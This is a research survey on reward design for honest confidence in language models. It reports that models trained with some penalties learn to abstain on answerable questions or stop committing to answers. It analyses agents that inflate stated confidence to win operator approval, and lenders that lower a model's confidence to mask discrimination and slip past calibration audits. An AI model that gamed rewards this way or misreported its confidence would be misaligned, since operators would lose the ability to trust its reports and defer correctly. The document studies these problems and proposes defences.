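Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add one point for a correct answer and keep the Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Whether this removes the problem depends on the size of the penalty relative to that point. With a penalty k times as large, the rewards are

f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −k·c²

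An honest model reports c = p, so its expected reward is

p·(1 − k(1 − p)²) − (1 − p)·k·p² = p − k·p(1 − p)

For the single penalty used in RLCR, k = 1 and the expected reward for an honest attempt is p². Any attempt with a chance of being right therefore earns more on average than giving up, which earns 0. For the doubled penalty, k = 2 and the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and 1/2. If the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, which is less than it would earn by giving up.

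| True chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Doubled penalty plus 1 for a right answer | Single penalty plus 1 for a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 30% | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

In general, giving up gives a higher expected score when p is below 1 − 1/k. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but a harsher one. Under the scheme Tan and colleagues call Log-1, where f(c) = 1 + ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c), giving up gives a higher expected score whenever the true chance of being correct is below about 65%.

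Damani and colleagues tested the single penalty on Qwen2.5-7B with questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Training with the penalty gave an accuracy of 62.1% and a calibration error of 3%, compared with 63.0% and 37% after training for correctness alone.

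The stated confidence also became useful for selection. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance level) after correctness-only training. A separate model of the same size, trained only to predict whether the answers were right, reached 66%. On six other datasets, RLCR's calibration error was 21%, much lower than the 46% after correctness-only training but still too high for an operator to safely set a threshold on the stated confidence.

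### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which pairs of functions f and g remove the incentive to give up. For smooth functions, there are three conditions:

1. c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0 at every c.
2. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. At a confidence close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions ensure that no other report beats an honest one for any given answer. To see what the third adds, write the honest model's expected reward as M(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p). Because of the first condition, its slope is simply

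M′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

Becoming more accurate therefore raises the reward only if, at the model's current confidence, a right answer earns more than a wrong one. The gap between the two rewards is smallest at zero confidence, because f rises and g falls as confidence increases, so checking it there is enough. Under the single Brier penalty the gap is 2c, which is never negative. Under the doubled penalty it is 4c − 1, which is negative below c = 1/4.

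A model can exploit this without giving up completely. If its true chance of being correct is 20%, an honest attempt under the doubled penalty earns −0.12. If it spoils half of its answers at random and reports 10% confidence, it earns −0.08. Between 25% and 50%, becoming slightly more accurate raises the reward, but giving up altogether still earns more.

A logarithmic penalty always violates the third condition, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Damani and colleagues had already noted that such a penalty can reward wrong answers. The practical remedy is to shrink the penalty and restrict the range of confidences a model can report. Tan and colleagues multiplied the logarithms by about 0.19, which made the scheme safe for every confidence above 1/203. Their models could not report a confidence below 1/202, and accuracy stayed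 close to that of models trained only for correctness.

### Giving up on the hard questions

To see whether models find these loopholes, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each reward and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty. In their modified HotpotQA, easy questions come with both relevant passages and medium questions with one. Hard questions come with neither, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of mathematics problems.

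| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Single Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% | 31.2% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. We would expect this if the model abstains on questions it is unlikely to get right, and its responses at the end of training support this reading. It answered one question with the same company name eight times, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. On another, it responded eight times with phrases such as "Unknown" or "Not provided" and a confidence of 0. On a third, it guessed twice and abstained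 six times.

On DeepMath, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to about zero at every level of difficulty, even on problems the model could have solved more than half the time. This is possibly because missing passages are easy to notice, whereas it is hard to tell which mathematics problems are too difficult without trying them. A model that can't tell which problems it can solve may learn to give up on all of them.

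The incentive does not always lead to hacking. On BigMath, the doubled penalty had almost no effect, even though the model's accuracy on hard problems was well below 50%. Qwen 3 4B learned to give up on HotpotQA but not on DeepMath. How often a model declines to answer before training may matter, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model sometimes produces. Before training, Qwen 3 4B declined about 27% of the hard HotpotQA questions and only 3% of the DeepMath problems. But Gemma 4 E2B declined 42% of the hard HotpotQA questions before training and still did not learn to give up under Log-1. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when hacking occurs.

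A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. In one run with the single Brier penalty, the model's stated confidence stayed at about 10 out of 100 for hundreds of updates, while it described its answers as certain in its written explanations. The model had apparently come to treat 10 as the top of the scale. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated such runs.

Safe rewards also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence. An operator worried about confident errors might prefer a scheme with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which very heavily penalises wrong answers given with high confidence. This scheme meets all three conditions, but its accuracy on hard DeepMath problems was only 29.2%. Tan and colleagues suggest that such rewards favour low-confidence responses early in training. Those responses are less often right, so the model has fewer correct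 solutions to learn from.

### Why calibration tests miss it

Confidence reward hacking improves the usual measures of confidence. On the hard HotpotQA questions, Gemma 4 E2B was right 6.7% of the time after training with the doubled penalty and 21.0% after training with the single one. But with the doubled penalty, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the single penalty, and the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.05 instead of 0.15. After training on the Brier penalty alone, the same model had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.003 and no correct answers. An evaluator who looked only at calibration and ranking would therefore choose a model that gave few or no correct answers.

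In a system with a deferral rule, this matters little for questions that would go to a human anyway. If the threshold is 0.8, a question the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly is deferred whether or not the model attempts it. But accuracy also fell on easy HotpotQA questions and disappeared on DeepMath, so the human would receive many cases that the model could have handled. The model also stops practising on the questions it gives up on, where it has most to learn.

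### Non-answers under a reward for style

Rewards that do not involve confidence can also lead to strategic abstention, where a model avoids giving an answer because that earns more reward. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for three surface features: the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right, or whether the model gave one at all. They instructed the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

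On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% after. Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. When the model did answer, it was right 55.6% of the time before training and 65.7% after, but the second figure is based on only about 35 responses.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that under such a reward, never committing to an answer scores at least as high as any policy with the same surface features, and strictly higher than a policy that sometimes gives a short, direct answer. The proof assumes that a response can contain as many citations and legal terms with a final answer as without one.

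It is less clear that the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so the limit may have cut off the final line. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations without a test that allows longer responses, and they trained the model only once. In either case, the reward did not encourage the model to leave room for an answer.

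They had also built a diagnostic score to detect responses that look lawyerly, correct or not. It ran from 0 to 1 and used the same three features as the reward, with length by far the most important. After training, nearly every response scored close to 0.99, so the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong or missing ones. A second structure predictor has the same weakness if a protein designer adds it to the search.

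Checking the form of citations worked no better. A program extracted 12 case names from one set of trained responses, and all of them looked plausible, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case Bowers v. Hardwick. Sahoo and Shenk recommend looking up citations in a case database. They also propose penalising missing answers, asking for the answer at the start, and adding a reward for correctness. They estimate that this reward would need to be about two points, because a bare "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1 and the trained model's responses earned about 1.0.

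### Stated penalties for wrong answers

In many applications, operators want a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

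They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t along with the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the confidence threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Several examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

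Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state the threshold, because otherwise no single model can be best for every purpose. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would score best when it was high and a bolder one when it was low. With a stated threshold, a model can adjust its answers, so the same model can be best at all thresholds. They also want these penalties in mainstream benchmarks, since a separate test for false statements would have little influence if the best-known rankings still rewarded guessing.

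Tan and colleagues show that this proposal and the safe confidence rewards are closely related. Suppose the model takes the same question under every possible threshold at once, with weight w(t) on threshold t. Stating a confidence of c means answering wherever t is below c and abstaining elsewhere. The total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), these integrals give 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², the rewards used in RLCR. Apart from constants added to f and g, every reward that meets the three conditions has this integral form.

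The doubled Brier penalty does not, but it creates its own abstention threshold. Giving up earns the model more reward than answering when its chance of being correct is below 1 − 1/k, so a designer who wants it to abstain below t could choose k = 1/(1 − t), for example k = 4 for a threshold of 75%. Giving up, which Tan and colleagues call hacking, would then be the intended behaviour. The experiments on DeepMath suggest that this is risky, because the model may give up on far more questions than the formula implies.

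Penalizing wrong answers also does not, by itself, reveal strategic abstention. If missing answers count as "I don't know" and the threshold is 75%, Sahoo and Shenk's legal model would score −0.70 points per question before training and −0.04 afterward. The score would improve greatly even though accuracy collapsed, and a model that never answered would score higher still, at 0. Evaluators therefore also have to report coverage.

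### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A stated threshold helps only if it changes which questions the model answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 short factual questions. The prompts used an equivalent scale, on which abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns 0.

At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time. This was partly because the models lacked knowledge. When forced to answer, they got only 35% to 61% of the questions right, so they would have had to be very good at choosing which questions to answer to gain anything.

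The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the threshold. On a subset of 500 questions, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at higher thresholds. An evaluator who saw only the rise to 91% might conclude that the models were following the rule.

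Moon also looked for decisions inconsistent with any fixed belief about the answer. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer it at 90%. Without the "I abstain" line, one version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions.

The models might have failed because they could not estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average response was 0.04. So these models did not apply the rule even when they were told the probability.

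Larger models respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. In another experiment Moon cites, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

Training on stated thresholds has had limited success. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with two thresholds, and it did not follow other thresholds consistently. A version trained on four thresholds did answer less often as the threshold rose, but its choices of which questions to answer often broke its training rule. Moon summarises earlier studies that had similar difficulties. In one, reinforcement learning left the model's decisions insensitive to the stated threshold, and in another, a model allowed to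 abstain ended up always doing so. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better.

The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model, as in an ordinary deferral rule. Moon asked each model a two-option question about whether its own answer was correct, and recorded the probability it assigned to "correct". Moon then calibrated these probabilities on labelled questions and accepted an answer only if its calibrated probability exceeded t, so coverage cannot rise as the threshold rises. When the labelled questions came from the same source as the test questions, this rule clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%. But it did worse than the prompt at a threshold of 75% when Moon calibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another with more obscure subjects.

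## Agents whose stated confidence decides whether they may act

The rewards for honest confidence in the previous section assume that a model gains nothing from a high confidence score except the reward for accuracy. In deployment, the score often determines whether a system may act. An operator might let a coding agent change a program directly if it reports 92% confidence, but send the change to a reviewer if it reports 60%. If training also rewards the agent for completed work, reporting high confidence can increase its total reward even when the report is inaccurate.

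### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

This conflict is older than AI agents. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall otherwise. A proper scoring rule pays the weather forecaster for accuracy, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may give up some of that payment by overstating the chance of rain to get the hall rented.

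Boutilier proposes a compensation rule, which sets the payment so that it and whatever the forecaster gains from the decision add up to a proper score. In the simplest case, if renting the hall is worth $50 to the forecaster, the mayor pays $50 less whenever she rents it. This works exactly only if she knows the forecaster's stake. For cases where she knows it roughly, Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecast can be from the truth and how much worse her decision can get.

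Othman and Sandholm (2010) and Chen and colleagues (2014) studied forecasters who care only about their payment. The difficulty is that the decision determines which forecasts anyone can check. A firm that asks how well two products would sell and launches only one never learns how well the other would have sold. Chen and colleagues showed that honest forecasts are optimal for the forecasters if the firm gives every option some chance of being chosen and corrects the payments for those chances. The firm must then sometimes launch the product it expects to do worse.

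### The approval prize

In May 2026, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, applied this line of work to AI agents. An agent knows the chance p that its action will succeed and reports a confidence r. The operator approves the action with probability q(r). The agent pays a Brier penalty for inaccuracy, and approval gives it an extra reward. Leaving out a term that the report cannot change, its expected payoff is

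−(r − p)² + v·q(r)

Here v is the approval prize, the value of approval to the agent in units of the accuracy penalty. A prize of 0.04 offsets the penalty for overstating the chance of success by 20 percentage points, because 0.2² = 0.04.

When Lovén and colleagues write as if the agent chose its report strategically, they are describing what the reward favours. A language model doesn't have to represent p for this description to apply.

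### Raising the threshold

Suppose the operator approves every report of at least t. An agent with p below t can report honestly, which gives a payoff of 0, or report exactly t, which gives v − (t − p)². A higher report would cost more accuracy and gain nothing further. The agent therefore inflates its report whenever

v > (t − p)², or equivalently p > t − √v

With a prize of 0.04, √v is 0.2. An operator who wants only agents with at least a 70% chance of success, and so sets the threshold at 0.70, will approve every agent above 50%. A threshold of 0.90 would approve exactly those above 70%.

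| True chance of success | Outcome at threshold 0.70 | Outcome at threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | reports 45%, rejected | reports 45%, rejected |
| 55% | reports 70%, approved | reports 55%, rejected |
| 65% | reports 70%, approved | reports 65%, rejected |
| 75% | reports 75%, approved | reports 90%, approved |
| 85% | reports 85%, approved | reports 90%, approved |
| 95% | reports 95%, approved | reports 95%, approved |

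If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the lower threshold gives 50% coverage and 25% selective risk. The higher threshold gives 30% coverage and 15% selective risk, the same as a threshold of 0.70 would give with honest reports.

A fifth of the agents exaggerate at either threshold, but the higher threshold changes which ones do. At 0.90, they are the agents the operator wants to approve, and they have to exaggerate to get approval. An agent that honestly reported an 80% chance of success would be turned away.

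*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) extends the result to other proper scoring rules. The right threshold is the report at which the accuracy penalty equals the prize for an agent exactly at the operator's break-even point. This threshold doesn't depend on how many agents are good or bad, so the operator doesn't need to know how often hard tasks come up.

### Why every useful rule rewards inflation

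One might hope that a cleverer approval rule would sort agents correctly and keep their reports honest. A short argument rules this out. If honesty is best for every agent, an agent with true chance p must not gain by reporting r, so

v·(q(r) − q(p)) ≤ (r − p)²

If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal steps, the probability of approval can rise by at most (1/n)²/v over each step, and so by at most 1/(n·v) over the whole range. Since n can be as large as we like, the probability cannot rise at all, and by the same argument it cannot fall. Any rule that keeps every report honest must therefore give all reports the same probability of approval, which makes the reports useless for deciding whom to approve.

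The operator's own interests favor a very different rule. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the operator, a failure −1, and handing the task to a human 0.4. The operator then does best by approving every agent whose chance of success, p, is above 70% and no agent below that. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any rule achieving this must give no approval to reports below 0.70 and reach full approval at the raised threshold. Under such a rule, all agents between the two points send the same report, so their reports are no longer honest and nobody can recover their true chances from them.

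Setting the probability of approval equal to the reported confidence distorts reports less, but it separates stronger agents from weaker ones poorly. Every agent adds v/2 to its report, or 2 percentage points when the prize v is 0.04. An operator who knows this can subtract it, but an agent with a 60% chance of success would still be approved 62% of the time, and one with an 80% chance only 82% of the time.

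In the example, the result would be the same if the probability of approval rose in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.80 to 1 at 0.90, instead of jumping at 0.90. A rule that is less steep than this everywhere cannot sort perfectly, but it loses little if its steepest part is almost this steep, because halving a small shortfall in steepness cuts the loss to about an eighth.

Lovén and colleagues recommend the Brier score partly because they expected most other scores to cause an unavoidable loss under smooth approval rules. Lovén and Tarkoma show that smooth rules can get arbitrarily close to perfect sorting under any standard score, so there is no unavoidable loss. The Brier score still has a smaller advantage, because many alternatives need a steeper rule.

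### Prizes too large for any threshold

An agent's stated confidence cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far the operator can raise the threshold. With the Brier score, a working threshold exists only if the prize is at most (1 − b)², where b is the break-even point. For a break-even point of 70%, the prize can be at most 0.09.

| Prize | Agents approved at threshold 0.90 | Threshold that admits exactly those above 70% |
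|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 80% | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | above 70% | 0.90 |
| 0.09 | above 60% | 1.00 |
| 0.16 | above 50% | none |

The limit on the prize falls as the operator's break-even point rises, from 0.01 at 90% to 0.0025 at 95%, so the method fails first where reliability matters most. Realistic prizes may well be larger than this. If approval were worth 0.1 points, a tenth of what RLCR gives for a right answer, the prize would be too large even for a break-even point of 70%.

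If the prize is above the limit, the operator can still approve at random. With a prize of 0.16, the operator could approve a random 56% of the reports of 100% and no other reports. This reduces the prize to 0.09 on average, so only agents above 70% gain by reporting 100%. However, 44% of the good cases still go to a human. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best the operator can do without approving any agent below the break-even point, but approving a few such agents might be better overall.

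Scoring confidence with a logarithmic penalty also helps. The penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, so a suitable threshold always exists. However, that threshold can be very high. It is about 99.5% when the break-even point is 70% and the prize is 1 in units of the logarithmic penalty. Tan and colleagues also found that such a penalty can teach a model to give up on questions it could have answered.

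### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The trilemma in the first paper's title concerns three properties an operator might want an agent to have together. An agent is helpful if it always picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is calibrated, in the strict sense used here, if it reports its true chance of success on every task. It has full autonomy if the operator approves everything it does.

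Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can have all three if, on some tasks, the best action has a chance of success below the approval threshold. The proof takes one step. On such a task, a helpful agent picks that action, a calibrated agent reports a chance below the threshold, and the operator then does not approve it. This is close to a restatement of the assumptions, and the results on the size of the inflation are more informative. But the theorem is useful for classifying what agents do instead, because with a sharp threshold any two of the properties are compatible:

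- An agent that gives up autonomy picks the best action, reports honestly and waits for permission.
- An agent that gives up calibration picks the best action and inflates its confidence to get approval.
- An agent that gives up helpfulness picks a safer action, which it can honestly report as likely to succeed.

The last of these is hard to see in the usual statistics. A coding agent that makes trivial edits to programs that need difficult rewrites can have high coverage, low selective risk and perfect calibration.

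The strict definition of calibration also matters, because an agent that reports its average success rate of 75% on every task, easy or hard, is calibrated on average and always passes a threshold of 0.70. An evaluator who checks only average calibration would conclude that the agent has all three properties.

### An experiment with best-of-N selection

Lovén and colleagues tested the predicted inflation using best-of-N instead of training. They gave the language model Qwen-2.5-7B 100 tasks with checkable answers: 40 in arithmetic, 30 factual questions and 30 in programming. The model generated up to 32 answers to each. The confidence score r was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens. They had first tried asking the model for its confidence, but it reported 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers and 95% confidence in the rest.

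They then selected the answer with the highest value of

−(r − y)² + v·(1 if r ≥ t, otherwise 0)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They combined six values of N, six prizes from 0 to 4, three thresholds and five random seeds, which makes 540 configurations.

Without a prize, selecting the best of 32 answers halved the Brier score, from about 0.55 for a single answer to 0.27. Raising the prize to 4 made the score 41% worse, but it was still better than for a single answer because the selection formula also favours right answers with high confidence. The effect sizes (difference in means divided by the standard deviation) were 1.31 for the improvement and 1.10 for the deterioration.

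The selected confidence scores also clustered just above the threshold, as the model predicts. On tasks where the language model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.70, 65.8% of the selected answers had a score between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 18.6% of single answers. Inflation on these tasks rose with the prize and levelled off once the prize reached 1.

The largest effect size was 5.35, for the difference in inflation between tasks below the threshold and the other tasks. Lovén and colleagues warn that this figure is exaggerated, because the test treats each answer as a separate observation instead of averaging by task, and because inflation on the other tasks is near zero by construction. Their control experiment gives a stronger reason to discount it. When they selected answers at random, the pile-up above the threshold and the effect of the prize disappeared, but this difference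 remained, with an effect size of 6.47. The difference mostly reflects the model's existing overconfidence on hard tasks.

All five predictions also held for Gemma 2 and Yi, which have 9 billion parameters each. The effect of the prize on the Brier score was 0.76 for Gemma and 1.06 for Yi. The researchers fixed their tests in advance, later revised two of the five, and published both versions.

The experiment is weaker evidence about trained agents than it might appear from these numbers. The selection formula includes the prize, so it was bound to favour scores above the threshold if the model produced any. The experiment mainly shows how far the 32 answers allowed this to happen. No model learned to inflate its scores, and none of the predictions concerned the raised threshold. The smallest prize above zero, 0.25, is already too large for a raised threshold to work if the break-even point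 is above 50%.

### What the operator has to know

The raised threshold depends on the size of the prize, which comes from the agent's training and may be hard to measure. An operator who assumes a prize of 0.04 and sets the threshold at 0.90 will admit agents whose actual confidence is as low as 60% if the true prize is 0.09, and will turn away agents whose actual confidence is between 70% and 80% if it is 0.01. The prize can also vary between tasks, and an operator with a single threshold is then most lenient on the tasks where the agent gains most from approval. Lovén and colleagues note that in some such cases no single threshold sorts the agents correctly.

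Auditing the approved cases doesn't reliably lead to the right threshold. Suppose again that the true chances are spread evenly and the prize is 0.04. At a threshold of 0.70, the operator would find that agents reporting exactly 70% succeed only 60% of the time. The operator might then raise the threshold until agents reporting exactly that threshold succeed 70% of the time, which happens at 0.80. But the true chances of the agents reporting 80% range from 60% to 80%, so half of them are below 70% and should not have been approved.

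The audit also needs many labelled cases. By the bound in the first paper, about 600 cases with the same reported confidence are enough to detect inflation of 10 percentage points with at most a 5% chance of either kind of error. For inflation of 2 percentage points, about 15,000 are enough.

The distribution of reports is a quicker warning sign. In the example, with a threshold of 0.90, a fifth of all reports would be exactly 90%, and none would fall between 70% and 90%. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that honest reports would not normally produce such a spike. The spike shows that agents are inflating their reports, but not which agents have the lower chances.

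### Timing, actions and missing outcomes

In both papers, the operator announces a rule and sticks to it, and the agent then adapts. If the operator and agent act at the same time, a straight-line rule still can't sort agents perfectly, but the formula for the raised threshold no longer applies. Neither case covers operators who adjust thresholds after every audit while developers retrain the agent.

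The calculation also assumes that the agent's action is fixed and only its report can vary. An agent with a safer alternative might switch to it instead of exaggerating, and Lovén and colleagues leave open which rule would then be best. Real agents may also have several kinds of private information, such as the chance of success and the damage a failure would do, while the approval rule uses only one number.

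Another assumption is that the agent is scored on every report, even when the operator rejects the action. In practice, nobody may find out whether a rejected action would have worked, a problem that Othman and Sandholm studied. If only approved actions are scored, the incentive can reverse. An honest agent with a 95% chance of success incurs an average Brier penalty of 0.0475. With a prize of 0.04, it would do better to report low confidence and avoid being scored.

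### Whether training finds the inflated report

With a sharp threshold for approval, honest reporting is a local optimum. If the threshold is 70%, an agent with a 55% chance of success that reports 56% is slightly less accurate and still isn't approved. It benefits only if it jumps to 70%. Training that makes small adjustments to an honest agent may therefore never lead it to inflate its confidence.

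Random variation in the reports changes this. If an honest agent's reports vary around 55%, a few will reach the threshold and earn the prize, and training will make such reports more likely. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under the Brier score, training always raises an honest agent's average report if the variation follows a symmetric, bell-shaped distribution without cut-offs, such as the normal distribution. For skewed distributions, they find cases in which training would leave the average unchanged or lower it.

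Evidence from the previous section also suggests that real models might not reach the optimum. Gemma 4 E2B did not learn to give up on questions even when the reward favoured it, and the models Moon tested barely responded to stated thresholds. Lovén and colleagues say that whether inflation appears under ordinary training still needs to be tested.

The raised threshold is correct only if inflation is complete. If the agents in the example were honest, a threshold of 0.90 would reduce coverage from 30% to 10%, sending two thirds of the suitable cases to a human. An operator therefore needs to measure how an agent reports its confidence before deciding how far to raise the threshold.

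### Reducing or cancelling the prize

The most direct remedy is to reward approval less, or accuracy more, during training. Cutting the reward for approval from 0.04 to 0.01 halves the largest overstatement of confidence, from 20 to 10 percentage points, and lowers the required threshold from 0.90 to 0.80.

A developer could also cancel the prize by charging the agent the same amount whenever it gets approval, as in Boutilier's compensation rule. The agent then reports honestly, and a threshold of 0.70 works as intended. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus a charge for approval. But an operator who buys a finished model may have no way to charge it, and setting the charge again requires knowing the prize.

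If raising the threshold would work, the charge improves the reports but not the approval decisions. Whether the charge is worthwhile then depends on who else uses the reports. Inflation is tolerable if the number is discarded after each decision, but a doctor who reads a triage score, or an insurer who bases a premium on a reported risk, needs the true value. If the prize is too large for any threshold to work, the charge also improves the decisions.

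### Commitment and a separate assessor

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies that do not require changing the prize. Both reduce autonomy somewhat to obtain honest reports and the best choice of action.

The first is commitment, where the operator decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone. The agent must hand every other task to a person or a stronger system, along with any task on which its chance of success is below the threshold. This only works if that person or system is good enough to take the best action, so it fails if a reviewer approves everything without looking.

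Commitment also needs some way to prevent false reports, because an agent just below the threshold would still gain by exaggerating. The paper assumes an enforcement mechanism that prevents this, so checking whether reports are honest remains a hard practical problem.

The second remedy is to have one model choose the action and another, the assessor, report the chance that it will succeed. The assessor's reward depends only on accuracy, so it gains nothing by inflating the estimate, and the operator can use the break-even point as the threshold for acting. In the version Lovén and colleagues analyse, nobody carries out the rejected actions, so the operator loses whatever they would have been worth.

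The assessor also has to know as much about the actor's chances as the actor does. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the answering model's own stated confidence ranked answers slightly better than a separate model trained to judge them did. Errors near the threshold are harmful and easy to overlook. If the assessor's estimates have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, its average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0025. Yet if true chances are spread evenly, about 4% of cases would fall on the wrong side of the threshold, half of them wrongly approved. Halving the noise would cut the extra penalty by three quarters but wrong decisions by only half.

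Separating the actor from the assessor also leaves the actor's incentives unchanged. The proof assumes that the actor always picks the best action and that the assessor's estimate matches the true chance of success. If training rewards the actor for approval, the actor may instead learn to produce work that the assessor overrates, just as language models learn to exploit a reward model's errors. Keeping approval out of the actor's reward would remove this pressure, but the actor would then have little incentive to inflate its own reports even without a separate assessor.

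## Deliberate manipulation of confidence scores

The agents in the previous section could win approval by overstating their confidence. A model's owner, or anyone who supplies its inputs, can also deliberately change a confidence score, and may gain by lowering it. A low score looks like caution, so it attracts less suspicion than a wrong answer.

### Turning applicants away as uncertain

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could lead to charges of discrimination, so the lender lowers its model's confidence for that group instead. The lender's abstention rule then triggers a slow review or a request for more documents, and many of these applicants give up. Regulators see few rejections, and the lender can say it is being careful.

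The confidence score here is the probability of the most likely label. If a loan model assigns 60% to repayment and 40% to default, it predicts repayment, but its confidence is below a threshold of 80%. Rabanser and colleagues trained models to give the correct label only slightly more probability than any other label within a chosen group, and to behave normally elsewhere.

They tested this on several datasets: Credit (loan repayment), Adult (whether a person earns over $50,000), UTKFace (age in photographs), and CIFAR-100 (everyday objects). The last column of the table gives the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin where the manipulated scores were meant to fall.

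| Dataset and targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Gap in targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.9%, 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Adult: married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.02%, 84.93% | 1.1%, 2.3% | 9.2% |
| UTKFace: white men | 22.9% | 56.91%, 56.98% | 6.7%, 17.3% | 32.9% |
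| CIFAR-100: willow trees | 1.0% | 83.98%, 83.92% | 6.6%, 18.2% | 58.5% |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case, because the predicted labels stayed almost the same. Comparing accuracy between groups wouldn't reveal the manipulation either. On Credit, the manipulated model was right about 93.7% of the targeted applicants, better than its overall average. A regulator could compare abstention rates instead, but a high rate for one group doesn't prove wrongdoing, since some groups are harder to predict.

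### Looking for underconfidence

Calibration can distinguish real uncertainty from artificial uncertainty. The model gives the targeted applicants confidence scores near 60%, but about 94% of its predictions for them are right. The proposed audit runs the model on a reference set of labelled cases and fails it if accuracy and confidence differ by more than a public tolerance in any bin.

Auditors need to check every bin. Since no real model is perfectly calibrated, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an overall calibration error of 1% to 3%. With a 3% limit, the manipulated Credit and Adult models would both pass, even though the gaps in their targeted bins were far larger. Both image models would fail even without manipulation.

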